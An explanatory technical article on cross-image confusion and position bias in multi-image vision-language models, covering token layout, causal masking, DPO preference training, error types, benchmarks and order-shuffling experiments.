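# Cross-image confusion and position bias in multi-image preference alignment

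## How a vision-language model reads several images and learns from preference pairs

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text as input. Many of these models accept several images at once, so a user can ask about the pages of a scanned document or the differences between two photographs. Using several images can cause errors that a single image cannot. In cross-image confusion, the model takes content from the wrong image or blends two images. In position bias, its answers depend on where an image appears in the sequence, although the order should not matter. Multi-image preference alignment is one way to train a model to avoid these errors. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, one better and one worse, and train the model to make the better answer more probable relative to the worse one.

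*MIA-DPO* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example of the problem. When asked what colour the car in Image 2 was, the model gave the colour of the motorcycle in Image 3 instead of the correct answer, white. It used a colour from the input rather than making one up.

### From three images to one sequence

Suppose a user enters three photographs and then the question about the car. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA-1.5, an open model that much of the research in this area builds on. The model consists of an image encoder, a language model and a projector, a small two-layer network that connects them. The encoder takes each photograph as an image of 336 by 336 pixels, divides it into 24 rows of 24 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, and produces one vector (a list of numbers) per patch, 576 in all. The projector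 then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The mapped vectors are usually called image tokens, and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) compares them to a short sequence of "visual words".

Three photographs therefore become 1,728 image tokens, while the question takes perhaps a dozen. *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) reports up to 2,880 tokens per image in LLaVA-NeXT, a higher-resolution successor, while the Idefics2 model compresses each image to 64. The number of tokens per image limits how many images fit into an input. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Mantis* that a language model with room for about 8,000 tokens can take at most 14 images at 576 tokens each, or 128 at 64 tokens each.

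In this design the encoder processes each image separately, so the projector outputs the same 576 vectors for the car photograph whether it comes first, second or third. Nothing in those vectors identifies the photograph as Image 2.

The software next joins all the image and text tokens into one sequence. The layout can vary. *LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave* (2024) trained its model on two formats, one with all the image tokens before the prompt and one with each image where it belongs in the text. In the example, the order is Image 1, Image 2, Image 3, question.

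Inside the language model, each layer updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. Attention weights determine how much comes from where. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Back and Forth*, write the standard calculation as

$$\mathbf{A} = \mathrm{Softmax}\left(\frac{\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{K}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + \mathbf{M}\right)$$

The layer computes a query vector and a key vector for every token, and the matrices **Q** and **K** hold these for the whole sequence. The dot product of token *i*'s query and token *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the vector length *d*, measures how relevant *j* is to *i*. The softmax function turns each token's scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1. If the weight from *i* to *j* is 0.3, then *j* supplies 30% of the mixture that the layer passes to *i*. Real models repeat this calculation in parallel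 "heads" and over dozens of layers, so there is no single attention weight between a word and an image. Getting one number requires choosing layers or averaging over them.

The remaining term, **M**, is the causal mask. It is 0 where *j* is the token itself or an earlier one, and minus infinity where *j* comes later, which makes the weight on every later token zero. For example, a token from Image 2 might have scores of 1 for a token in Image 1, 2 for itself and 2 for a token in Image 3. Its weights on those tokens would be 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42 without the mask, and 0.27, 0.73 and 0 with it.

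For whole images the rule gives this grid, in which each row shows what the tokens on the left can attend to:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Image 1** | itself, up to the current token | no | no | no |
| **Image 2** | yes | itself, up to the current token | no | no |
| **Image 3** | yes | yes | itself, up to the current token | no |
| **Question** | yes | yes | yes | itself, up to the current token |

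Information flows between images in only one direction, which Yang and colleagues regard as a built-in source of position bias. The grid also narrows down where the error about the car can arise. If the images enter as a sequence, the tokens of Image 2 cannot contain anything from Image 3, so the motorcycle's colour never reaches the car's tokens. The mix-up must happen in later tokens, either those of Image 3, which can attend to the car, or those of the question and answer, which can attend to all the images. If the motorcycle's image came before the car's, the mix-up could also happen in the car's tokens, because they could take in information from the motorcycle's.

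To answer correctly, the model has to connect the words "Image 2" in the question with the right 576 of the 1,728 tokens. Its only cues are the order of the tokens, any separators between the images, and any labels in the text. Jiang and colleagues argue that a good input format should clearly mark the boundaries between images and number each image. Their format starts with the word "image" and a number, followed by an opening marker, the image tokens, and a closing marker.

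The model still has to learn what the labels mean. Jiang and colleagues call this skill co-reference, and about 320,000 of the 721,000 multi-image examples in their training set teach it. They made these examples by joining several single-image conversations and adding phrases such as "For the second image" to the questions. LLaVA-1.5 had no such training, and its developers list the lack of multiple-image understanding among its limitations. Even after this training, a model can fail to connect a question about Image 2 to the tokens of Image 2, because it has learned that link and the architecture doesn't enforce it.

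### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Training the model on more correct answers can make wrong answers more probable too. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* with a text-only model and school arithmetic problems. When they trained the model only on correct solutions, the probability of incorrect solutions also rose and stayed close to that of the correct ones. Right and wrong answers to the same question share most of their wording, as do "The car is white" and "The car is red".

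A preference pair consists of an input *x*, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In the example, *x* is the three photographs with the question, $y_w$ is "The car is white" and, if the motorcycle is red, $y_l$ is "The car is red". In the original scheme, people compare two answers from the model and mark the one they prefer. Researchers working with multiple images often construct the pairs automatically. For example, Liu and colleagues take the chosen answer from an existing dataset and select the rejected answer from the model's own answers, based on which parts of the input the model attended to.

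Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the usual way to train on such pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, developed it to replace a longer procedure in which developers first train a separate reward model to score answers and then use reinforcement learning to raise the scores. That procedure aims for a high reward *r* but penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before the training. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem: the best model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

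$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

where π is the probability under the best model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the reference model, and *Z* the rescaling factor. *Z* is impractical to compute, but it depends only on the input. They then assume, following the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. *Z* is the same for both answers and cancels out. The loss for one pair is then

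$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and θ is its adjustable parameters. The log-ratio Δ(*y*) of an answer *y* is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under $\pi_\theta$ to its probability under the frozen copy. It is positive if the answer has become more probable and negative if less probable. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5.

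At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, which makes it about 7.4 times as probable as before, and the rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, which makes it about a twentieth as probable. With β at 0.1, the value Liu and colleagues use in MIA-DPO, the input to σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the loss has fallen to −log 0.62, or about 0.47. If the log-ratios were swapped, so that the rejected answer had become more probable, the loss would be about 0.97.

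β controls how far the model moves before the training loses its force. With β at 1, the same two log-ratios would bring the loss down to less than 0.01 and leave almost nothing to gain. With β at 0.1, the gap between the log-ratios would have to be ten times as wide to get there, so the model can drift further from its starting point. Each pair also carries its own weight in the update. Rafailov and colleagues show that the weight is larger the more the model favours the rejected answer, relative to the reference. In the worked example it falls from 0.5 at the start to about 0.38.

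The images enter this formula only as part of *x*, which is the same for both answers. The loss has no term for attention and no information about which image is correct, so the model can learn to use the correct image only from the difference between the two answers.

### Why developers add the NLL term

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −1 for the chosen answer and −6 for the rejected one gives the same loss, 0.47, as +2 and −3, even though at −1 the chosen answer is less probable than it was before training.

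This happens in practice. In the arithmetic experiments of Pang and colleagues, the probability of the chosen solutions fell during ordinary DPO training, even as the gap to the rejected ones kept growing. Their remedy was to add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which penalises the model directly for giving the chosen answer a low probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha \, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

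The constant α sets the weight of the term, and $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen answer. With the term, the probability of the chosen solutions rose, and after one round of training the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% with DPO alone on the same pairs. This result comes from a text-only model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, working through long solutions, and short answers about images may benefit less.

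Both multi-image methods adopted the term. Liu and colleagues cite training stability as their reason. Yang and colleagues add that DPO teaches the model which answer to prefer without teaching it to reproduce that answer word by word. Liu and colleagues set the weight to 0.1 and got worse average scores at 0.2 and 0.3, while Yang and colleagues, who worked with newer models and different data, set it between 2 and 2.5. The weight evidently needs tuning for each setup.

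### Why single-image pairs do not teach attribution

Preference training for vision-language models began with single images and mainly aimed to reduce invented content. In a typical pair for a photograph of a white car, the chosen answer is "white" and the rejected answer is a colour that appears nowhere in the picture. A model can learn from such pairs to mention only what it finds in its input, but it may still give the car the colour of a motorcycle in another image, because that colour is also in the input. Single-image pairs can't penalise this error because they contain no other image to draw on by mistake. Training a model to attribute details to the right image requires pairs with at least one distractor, which is an image the question is not about, and a rejected answer that draws on it.

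Liu and colleagues tested three single-image methods on LLaVA-1.5. LLaVA-RLHF relies on human preferences. HA-DPO has GPT-4 find and correct invented details in the model's answers, and POVID has GPT-4V insert plausible errors into correct answers. The table gives average scores in per cent:

| Training | Five multi-image benchmarks | Seven single-image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 40.4 | 51.6 |
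| LLaVA-RLHF | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| HA-DPO | 40.2 | 51.3 |
| POVID | 30.7 | 52.5 |

None of the three methods raised the multi-image average, and POVID lowered it by almost ten points while raising the single-image average. The result fits the argument but is weak evidence for it. The benchmarks test many skills besides attribution, and all three methods beat the untreated model on the one with questions about video frames. Much of POVID's drop comes from NLVR2, which asks whether a sentence about two photographs is true. POVID scored 21.4% there, while guessing would score about 50%, so the drop looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than confusion between the photographs.

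## Which errors occur with several images, and how to tell them apart

A low benchmark score, like POVID's on NLVR2, often doesn't show what went wrong, because a model can fail at multi-image tasks for unrelated reasons. Developers need to know the reason before they build preference pairs, since training on rejected answers that contain one kind of error may do little to prevent another.

### Four errors

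In sequence confusion, the model answers about a different image from the one the question names. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the model was asked about Image 3, which showed birds and sky, but answered from Image 4, which showed a train on its tracks. In element interference, the model gives an object in one image a property of something in another. In another example, it gave the car in Image 2 the colour of the motorcycle in Image 3. The two errors can be hard to tell apart when answers are short. If Image 3 in the second example had shown another car, the same wrong colour could have come from either error.

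Context omission means the model leaves one or more images out of its answer. For example, a model asked to describe four photographs in order might describe only the first, second and fourth. *Zooming from Context to Cue* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a captioning test called Context-AMBER-1K.

A model can also misread a detail, which means it uses the right image but sees something in it wrongly or misses it. It could make this error with a single image too. In an example from Li and colleagues, a model missed the scissors in Image 2 and reported silver blades in Image 1. They class this as a misread detail, but scissors usually have silver blades. The model may have moved the blades from Image 2 to Image 1, which would be element interference, and the wrong answer alone isn't enough to tell which error occurred.

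### Other names for these errors

Li and colleagues use "context conflation" for any answer that attributes content to the wrong image, such as placing a cat from Image 3 in Image 1. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) focus mainly on answers that blend content from different images. For example, when the target image showed yellow tulips and the other image showed red roses, their model chose the answer "yellow tulips and red roses".

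*Decoding the Pulse of Reasoning VLMs in Multi-Image Understanding Tasks* (2026) describes a case of "image identity confusion" in a model that had to find a photograph of the same building among five images. The model's written reasoning returned to Image 2 three times while its attention stayed mostly on Image 1, and it wrongly concluded that Image 2 matched. *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies pictures taken from several viewpoints, where interference can come from the wrong object ("cross-instance") or the wrong viewpoint ("cross-view").

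Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, divide the errors by cause. A selection failure occurs when the model picks the wrong image. In-context corruption occurs when distractors lower accuracy even though the prompt says which image to use. The table gives the nearest equivalents:

| Name in the literature | Nearest equivalent here |
|---|---|
| Context conflation | Sequence confusion and element interference |
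| Cross-image information leakage | Cross-image confusion in general, especially blends |
| Image identity confusion | Sequence confusion |
| Cross-view hallucination | Sequence confusion |
| Cross-instance hallucination | Element interference |
| Selection failure | Sequence confusion |
| In-context corruption | Element interference, plus details that the model misreads only when distractors are present |
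| Detail misinterpretation | Misread detail |

### Separating confusion from poor sight

A model that calls a white car red may have taken the colour from another image, or it may simply see the car badly. A test in three steps can separate these explanations:

1. Ask the question with the target image alone. Set aside every question that the model gets wrong, because no distractor can have caused the error.
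2. Ask the remaining questions again with distractors in the input, and change nothing else.
3. Compare each new wrong answer with the distractors. If the answer is true of one of them, count it as confusion.

Suppose a model answers 180 questions correctly when shown only the target image, but gets 36 of them wrong when distractors are added. If 24 of those wrong answers are true of a distractor, the confusion rate is 24 out of 180, or 13.3%. The other 12 wrong answers, 6.7% of the questions, are not true of any distractor. For example, the model might have called a white car blue when no image contained anything blue.

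*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure for single images. Its 524 images contain groups of three to six objects of the same class, such as a row of cars, and a typical question asks for the colour of the leftmost one. A wrong answer counts as misbinding if it is true of another car in the row. LLaVA-1.5 made this error on 34.0% of all questions, about three quarters of its wrong answers. Gemini-3.5-Flash made it on 5.8% of questions.

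Models therefore mix up objects even within one image, and a multi-image test has to allow for that. Step 1 removes cases where the model fails with the target alone. But if the target also contains a red van, a later answer of "red" could come from the van or from the distractor, so the distractor's colour should not appear anywhere in the target.

Small tests give rough estimates of the confusion rate. With 24 cases in 180 questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 19%. It would be wider if many questions used the same images, because a model tends to get those questions right or wrong together. Xu and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole images, with all their questions, when they calculate their intervals.

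### What goes wrong when distractors arrive

Huynh and colleagues carried out the first two steps on a large scale. They took 9,052 multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks and asked each one with the target alone and with one, two, three and five distractors. They kept the wording the same in every condition by removing references to a specific image, so "How many organs are in the image?" became "How many organs are there?" Across three open models, average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one distractor and by 13.3 points with five.

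Some of this loss comes from the longer input, regardless of what the distractors show. When Huynh and colleagues replaced the five distractors with plain black images of the same size, accuracy still fell by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the original loss. Without this control, a tester may blame the content of the distractors for failures that any extra image would have caused.

Lucky guesses are another source of error. A model that guesses on a question with four options passes step 1 a quarter of the time and will probably then fail step 2, which looks the same as being misled by the distractors. Huynh and colleagues asked each question once for every rotation of the options, so that the correct answer appeared in each position. Their stricter score counts a question as correct only if the model gets every rotation right, so a model that always picks the first option would never pass.

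They also tested whether the models could find the right image. On computer-generated scenes with five distractors, Qwen2.5-VL picked the right image 99.4% of the time and LLaVA-OneVision only 29.8%, where guessing would give 16.7%. Picking the wrong image could explain much of LLaVA-OneVision's loss in accuracy but explains little of Qwen2.5-VL's. Across the five benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL lost 13.1 points with five distractors, and naming the target in the prompt recovered only 2.3 of them. Deleting the other images after it chose correctly fully restored its accuracy.

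These experiments can't measure a confusion rate, because Huynh and colleagues chose distractors that would not support an answer to the question. For most of the benchmarks, they had another model check each candidate image and rejected sets where any image contained any of the objects in question. This keeps the questions unambiguous, but it also removes most of the content that a model could confuse with the target. Step 3 needs distractors that support a different answer, such as another vehicle in a different colour. The question then has to name the target image, and the tester has to know what each distractor shows.

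With several images, position bias can also turn a right answer wrong, so the target should appear in each position equally often. Park and colleagues regard leakage and position bias as separate problems. They tried SoFA, an existing correction for position bias, on a general multi-image benchmark, and it lowered the accuracy of four of six models. This is indirect evidence that the problems are separate, since the benchmark measures neither one by itself and they had to reimplement SoFA from its description.

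### Correcting for chance matches

Some wrong answers will be true of a distractor by luck. Let *F* be the number of failures with distractors, *M* the number of wrong answers that match a distractor, and *g* the probability that a wrong answer would match one by chance. If *c* failures are real confusions, the other *F* − *c* produce about *g*(*F* − *c*) lucky matches. So *M* = *c* + *g*(*F* − *c*), which gives

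$$c = \frac{M - gF}{1 - g}$$

Suppose the 180 questions have four options each, and one of the three wrong options is true of a distractor. A model that picks a wrong option at random will match the distractor a third of the time, so *g* = 1/3. With *F* = 36 and *M* = 24, *c* is 18, and the corrected confusion rate is 10% instead of 13.3%.

Real guesses are rarely so even. A model that can't see a car clearly may favour common car colours such as white, black and red. One way to estimate *g* is to compare the same 36 wrong answers with distractors from other questions, which were not in the model's input. If 9 of the 36 match, *g* is 0.25 and *c* is 20, or 11.1% of the questions.

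Replacing the distractor gives better evidence. A guess should stay the same, while a confused answer should change with the new image. In Park and colleagues' example with the yellow tulips, the model answered "yellow tulips and blue irises" when the other image showed blue irises, and "yellow tulips and sunflowers" when it showed sunflowers. This is only one example, but testers could apply the method to a whole question set.

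The main experiment in the same paper had no correction. Park and colleagues offered the models three captions for each of 500 pairs of images: a correct one for the target, one for the other image, and one that merged the two. With the target alone, the models favoured the correct caption. With both images, the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-3B assigned to the three captions all centred near a third. Park and colleagues interpret this as leakage, but a model that had lost track of the question and was guessing would produce the same result. Both wrong captions contain content from the other image, so every error looks like confusion and *g* is 1. A fourth caption, true of neither image, would have distinguished the two explanations.

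The result is clearer for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.7% when the second image was present, but it chose the merged caption less often. If it always chose one of the three captions, the extra errors must have come from choosing the other image's caption, which looks more like sequence confusion than blending.

### MIHBench

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *MIHBench*, describe their benchmark as the first for hallucination across several images. It has 4,000 yes/no questions about 3,527 images, and half of the correct answers in each task are "yes". The tasks are:

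- Existence (2,400 questions): whether an object appears in all of three images.
- Count (800 questions): whether two images contain the same number of an object.
- Identity (800 questions): whether four images show the same object. In half of the questions they show it from four viewpoints, and in the other half one of the images shows an object from a different category.

The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent, with the share of questions to which it answered "yes" in brackets:

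| Model | Existence | Count | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 71.6 (30.1) | 57.8 (10.5) | 68.8 (63.0) |
| Mantis | 63.7 (18.0) | 52.4 (8.4) | 62.6 (75.9) |
| InternVL2.5 | 74.0 (33.4) | 53.1 (6.1) | 71.4 (64.1) |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave | 75.8 (37.2) | 55.1 (10.9) | 51.9 (97.1) |

Guessing would score 50%, so none of the models did much better than chance on counts. They almost always answered "no". The wording may be part of the reason. In half of the questions where "yes" is correct, neither image contains the object, and a model may be less likely to answer that two images contain the same number of zebras when there are none. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-VL answered "yes" to only 73 of the 400 questions where it should have, so it must have got at least 127 of the 200 in which the object was present wrong. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave had the opposite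 bias on identity, where it answered "yes" 97% of the time.

None of the three tasks isolates confusion between images. Every question concerns all the images at once, so there is no target image, and a "yes" or "no" can't be traced to a particular one. Recognition errors also add up across images. A model that recognises an object in 80% of single images, and never mixes images up, would find it in all of three images 51% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL did about as well, correctly answering "yes" to 52% of these existence questions.

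If an object leaked from one image into another, the model would tend to say that all the images contain it when they don't. Based on the published scores, Qwen2.5-VL made that error on about 8% of the existence questions where the answer was "no", but it wrongly said "no" to 48% of those where the answer was "yes". Most of its errors on this task therefore came from missing objects that were there.

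On the count task, Li and colleagues also asked Mantis to count the objects in each image separately, and compared these counts with those in its joint answer. Mantis made errors both ways in 60.9% of cases, and the correlation between the two kinds of error was 0.62. The correlation is partly built in, because their definition covers errors in the joint answer where a separate count was already wrong. But it suggests that step 1 would identify many of the failures on this task as poor counting and remove them. Some would remain, as in one example where a model correctly found no traffic lights in an image on its own, then reported one when comparing that image with another.

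### A finer-grained benchmark

*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers more kinds of question. Its benchmark, MIOH, has 3,484 multiple-choice questions about 11,732 images. The four tasks are existence, counting, attributes ("red car") and position ("dog next to a cat"). Some questions are about the whole set of images, some are about a difference between images, and some are about which image fits a description.

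There are three ways of making the questions harder. Hard positives contain the object, but it is small or partly hidden. Hard negatives lack an object that the scene would lead one to expect, such as a frying pan in a kitchen. Other questions increase the number of images, to eight in the main results. The table gives the average accuracy of 29 models in per cent:

| Task | Easy | Hard negatives | Hard positives | Eight images | Average |
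|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 62.4 | 51.9 | 51.5 | 30.0 | 49.4 |
| Counting | 24.3 | 29.5 | 27.0 | 20.5 | 25.4 |
| Attributes | 37.5 | 32.9 | 31.3 | 26.9 | 32.4 |
| Position | 46.9 | 35.2 | 45.2 | 22.2 | 37.3 |

The average over all tasks was 36.1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both from 2025, scored 64.4% and 63.1%, and the best open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, scored 49.1%. Accuracy on counting hardly changed under pressure because, as Min and colleagues point out, it was already close to chance. The number of images had the largest effect, halving accuracy on the existence task. Hard positives and hard negatives mainly test recognition and the influence of expectations, which a single-image benchmark could also test.

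In an experiment resembling the target-alone test, Min and colleagues asked whether an object appeared in any of several images, then asked about each image separately and combined the answers. Every model they compared was more accurate when asked about the images separately, so having several images in the input reduces accuracy. But this experiment can't detect confusion between images. If a model wrongly places a dog from Image 1 in Image 3, the correct answer to "Is there a dog in any of these images?" is still "yes". The lost accuracy must come from images the model left out or details it misread.

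Questions that ask which image contains an object with a given attribute come much closer to testing for confusion between images. The models averaged 26.7% on them, and Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that a red car is somewhere in the set without knowing which image it is in. The averages alone don't prove this, because the questions about the whole set differ in format and are easier to guess. A direct test would ask about the red car in each image separately, keep the cases where the model is right about every image, and count how often it names the wrong image when it sees them together.

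## How image order changes answers, and why

If a user uploads three photographs and asks how many dogs they show in total, a model with position bias may give a different answer when the photographs are in a different order.

### The shuffling test

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, measured how often image order changes a model's answers. They took questions from four multi-image benchmarks (BLINK, Mantis-Eval, MuirBench and MIRB), leaving out tasks such as video understanding, in which the order is part of the question. The remaining tasks include spotting differences, matching attributes and completing visual analogies. They ran each benchmark several times, shuffling the images each time, and recorded the lowest, mean and highest accuracy. They also calculated prediction inconsistency, the share of questions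 the model answered differently in its best and worst runs.

The inconsistency was close to 30% for most of the open models and about 25% for GPT-4o. Accuracy changed much less. OpenFlamingo, an open model, scored between 30% and 38% on BLINK depending on the order.

Accuracy understates the effect of image order because most of the changed answers cancel out. Another open model, Idefics2, scored 43.26% on BLINK in its worst run and 48.68% in its best, a gap of 5.42 points, but 41.55% of its answers differed between the two. If every change was between a right answer and a wrong one, the best run got 23.5% of the questions right that the worst run got wrong, and the worst run got 18.1% right that the best run got wrong. Some changes were probably from one wrong answer to another, which would lower both figures equally. A model that guessed at random among four options would change its answer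 on 75% of the questions.

The gap between the best and worst runs tends to widen with more shuffles, because both runs are extremes. A fair comparison between models therefore needs the same number of shuffles for each.

### When the answer should change

Shuffling is a fair test only if the correct answer stays the same. Tian and colleagues kept all of Mantis-Eval because they judged most of its questions order-neutral. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, checked 70 of its questions and rejected 52 because the question or the answer options referred to an image by its position. If a question asks about "the second image", the correct answer may change after a shuffle. The inconsistency on Mantis-Eval is therefore hard to interpret, and the other three benchmarks give better evidence. The problem is much rarer in MedFrameQA, a medical benchmark, where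 Paruchuri and colleagues rejected 5 of 200 questions.

Testers can keep many of these questions if they update the image reference. When the white car moves from second to third place, "What colour is the car in Image 2?" becomes "What colour is the car in Image 3?" and the answer is still "white". This doesn't work for video frames or before-and-after pictures, because reversing them changes the events they show.

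The order of the answer options is a separate source of bias. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested it with LLaVA-1.5 on 191 questions about single images. When the model had to choose a letter, it gave the same answer in every order of the options on only 17.3% of the questions. When they removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, that share rose to 61.3%. To measure the effect of image order, a test should keep the options fixed and move only the images.

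In *Logit-Attention Divergence*, Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-OneVision which of eight images matched a caption. The model answered "7" about 49% of the time and never answered "4". Its accuracy was 98.87% when the right image was seventh and 0% when it was fourth. The model may favour the image in the seventh position, or it may favour the number 7. Giving the images random labels that don't match their positions would show which.

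### Accuracy at each position

Tian and colleagues created a task called Position-wise Question Answering to find out which image positions a model uses well. The model gives a separate answer for every image. For example, it might count the cats in each of ten images and reply with a list such as [3, 2, 0, ...]. The examples come from VQAv2, a large set of questions about single images. Each item combines examples that ask the same question about different images, so the correct answer for an image doesn't depend on its position or on the other images. The researchers collected 1,000 items for each of four lengths (5, 10, 15 and 20 images) and added four shuffled copies of every item.

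With ten images, OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose from 51.84% on the first to 59.71% on the last. With twenty, it rose from 36.79% to 50.17%. On the first of twenty images, the model was barely better than random guessing, which would score 34.49%. Most of the open models showed this recency bias. GPT-4o's accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, lowest in the middle of the sequence. Text-only language models often show the same curve when they read many documents.

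One weakness of the task is that the model gives its answers in the same order as the images. When it answers for the last image, it has already written all its other answers, which may help it keep to the format. This could explain some of the advantage of late images. Asking for the answers in reverse order, or asking about one image per question, would separate the effect of image position from that of answer order.

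The favoured position also depends on the task. In MIHBench's identity task, Li and colleagues moved the image with the different object from first place to last, and Mantis overlooked it more often the later it came. Recency bias would predict the opposite. Position can also affect text passages differently from images. In question answering with an image and several passages, *Lost at the End* (2026) found an advantage for the first passage over the last, whether the image was at the start or end of the prompt.

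### The causal mask and the position encodings

Two parts of a model carry information about order: the causal mask and the position encodings, which alter each token's query and key according to its place in the sequence. Tian and colleagues suspected the mask. They replaced it between images with two alternatives and left the attention between pieces of text as it was:

| Attention between images | Image 1 can attend to | Image 3 can attend to |
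|---|---|---|
| Causal (normal) | itself | Images 1 and 2, and itself |
| Isolated | itself | itself |
| Two-way | all the images | all the images |

Both alternatives made accuracy more even across positions but also lowered it, and isolated attention lowered it most. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to the models' training with causal attention, because a different mask produces internal vectors that the later layers were not trained on. They conclude that the causal mask between images is the main source of position bias.

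The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. As accuracy falls towards the level of guessing, it can't differ as much between positions, so the drop in accuracy could explain some of the evening-out. The experiment also kept the position encodings unchanged, because video tasks need them, so it can't compare the two possible causes.

Cheng and colleagues varied both, although with answer options instead of images. They asked LLaVA-1.5 75 four-option questions in all 24 orders of the options. In some runs they gave each option a fixed position encoding that depended on its content, wherever it stood in the input. In others they did the same with its place in the causal mask, or with both. The table gives the share of questions that the model answered identically in all 24 orders:

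| | Normal mask | Mask fixed by content |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal position encodings** | 49.3% | 26.7% |
| **Encodings fixed by content** | 20.0% | 96.0% |

Fixing only the mask or only the encodings made the answers less stable, while fixing both made them almost completely stable. With both fixed, the 2025 models Qwen2.5-VL-3B and InternVL3.5-4B each reached 94.6%. This doesn't directly contradict Tian and colleagues, because their alternative masks treat all the images alike, while the fixed mask here still puts the options in an order that conflicts with the normal encodings. But the result suggests that the mask is only part of the cause.

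Cheng and colleagues then changed both parts for images. They gave two images the same starting position and blocked attention between them, without any training. They tested this on 153 comparisons of two books and 1,000 yes/no questions about pairs of images, asking each question in both orders. All figures are in per cent, before and after the change:

| Model | Questions | Answers that changed after a swap | Mean accuracy |
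|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Books | 7.8 → 0.7 | 74.8 → 77.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Yes/no | 26.5 → 1.2 | 77.8 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Books | 9.2 → 2.0 | 61.4 → 84.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Yes/no | 18.5 → 1.8 | 66.3 → 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Books | 9.2 → 3.9 | 52.9 → 80.4 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | Yes/no | 12.1 → 0.5 | 76.6 → 75.9 |

Isolating the images barely reduced accuracy here, and on the book questions two of the models gained more than 20 points. The difference from the earlier experiment may come from the shared positions or from the number of images, which was two instead of five to twenty. Isolation also prevents the tokens of one image from absorbing content from the other, so part of the gain could come from less cross-image confusion, which Cheng and colleagues didn't test for.

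The few changes that remain may come from rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In the experiment with answer options, sharing positions and isolating the options gave identical answers on 93.3% of LLaVA-1.5's questions with 16-bit numbers and on all of them with 32-bit numbers.

### SoFt Attention

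Tian and colleagues proposed a compromise between causal and two-way attention, called SoFt Attention (SoFA). It needs no training and mixes the two masks:

$$\mathbf{M}_{\text{soft}} = (1-\sigma)\,\mathbf{M}_{\text{causal}} + \sigma\,\mathbf{M}_{\text{two-way}}$$

These masks contain 1 where a token may attend to another and 0 where it may not, and the model multiplies its attention weights by them. When a token attends to a later image, its entry is 0 in the causal mask and 1 in the two-way mask, so the mixed entry is σ, a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the function σ in the DPO loss. All other permitted entries stay at 1.

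In the earlier example, the attention weights from a token in Image 2 to tokens in Images 1, 2 and 3 were 0.27, 0.73 and 0 with the causal mask, and 0.16, 0.42 and 0.42 without it. With σ at 0.5, the weights are about 0.20, 0.54 and 0.27 after rescaling to add up to 1. Image 2 receives some information from Image 3, but less than with full two-way attention. Tian and colleagues apply the mixed mask only in every second layer to stay closer to the training conditions.

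The table shows the results on the order-neutral tasks from BLINK, in per cent:

| Model | Lowest to highest accuracy | With SoFA | Inconsistency | With SoFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics2 | 43.26–48.68 | 47.18–49.12 | 41.55 | 12.36 |
| InternVL2 | 38.81–43.74 | 41.64–43.51 | 30.18 | 7.16 |
| VILA | 45.93–51.42 | 48.27–51.17 | 25.33 | 10.68 |
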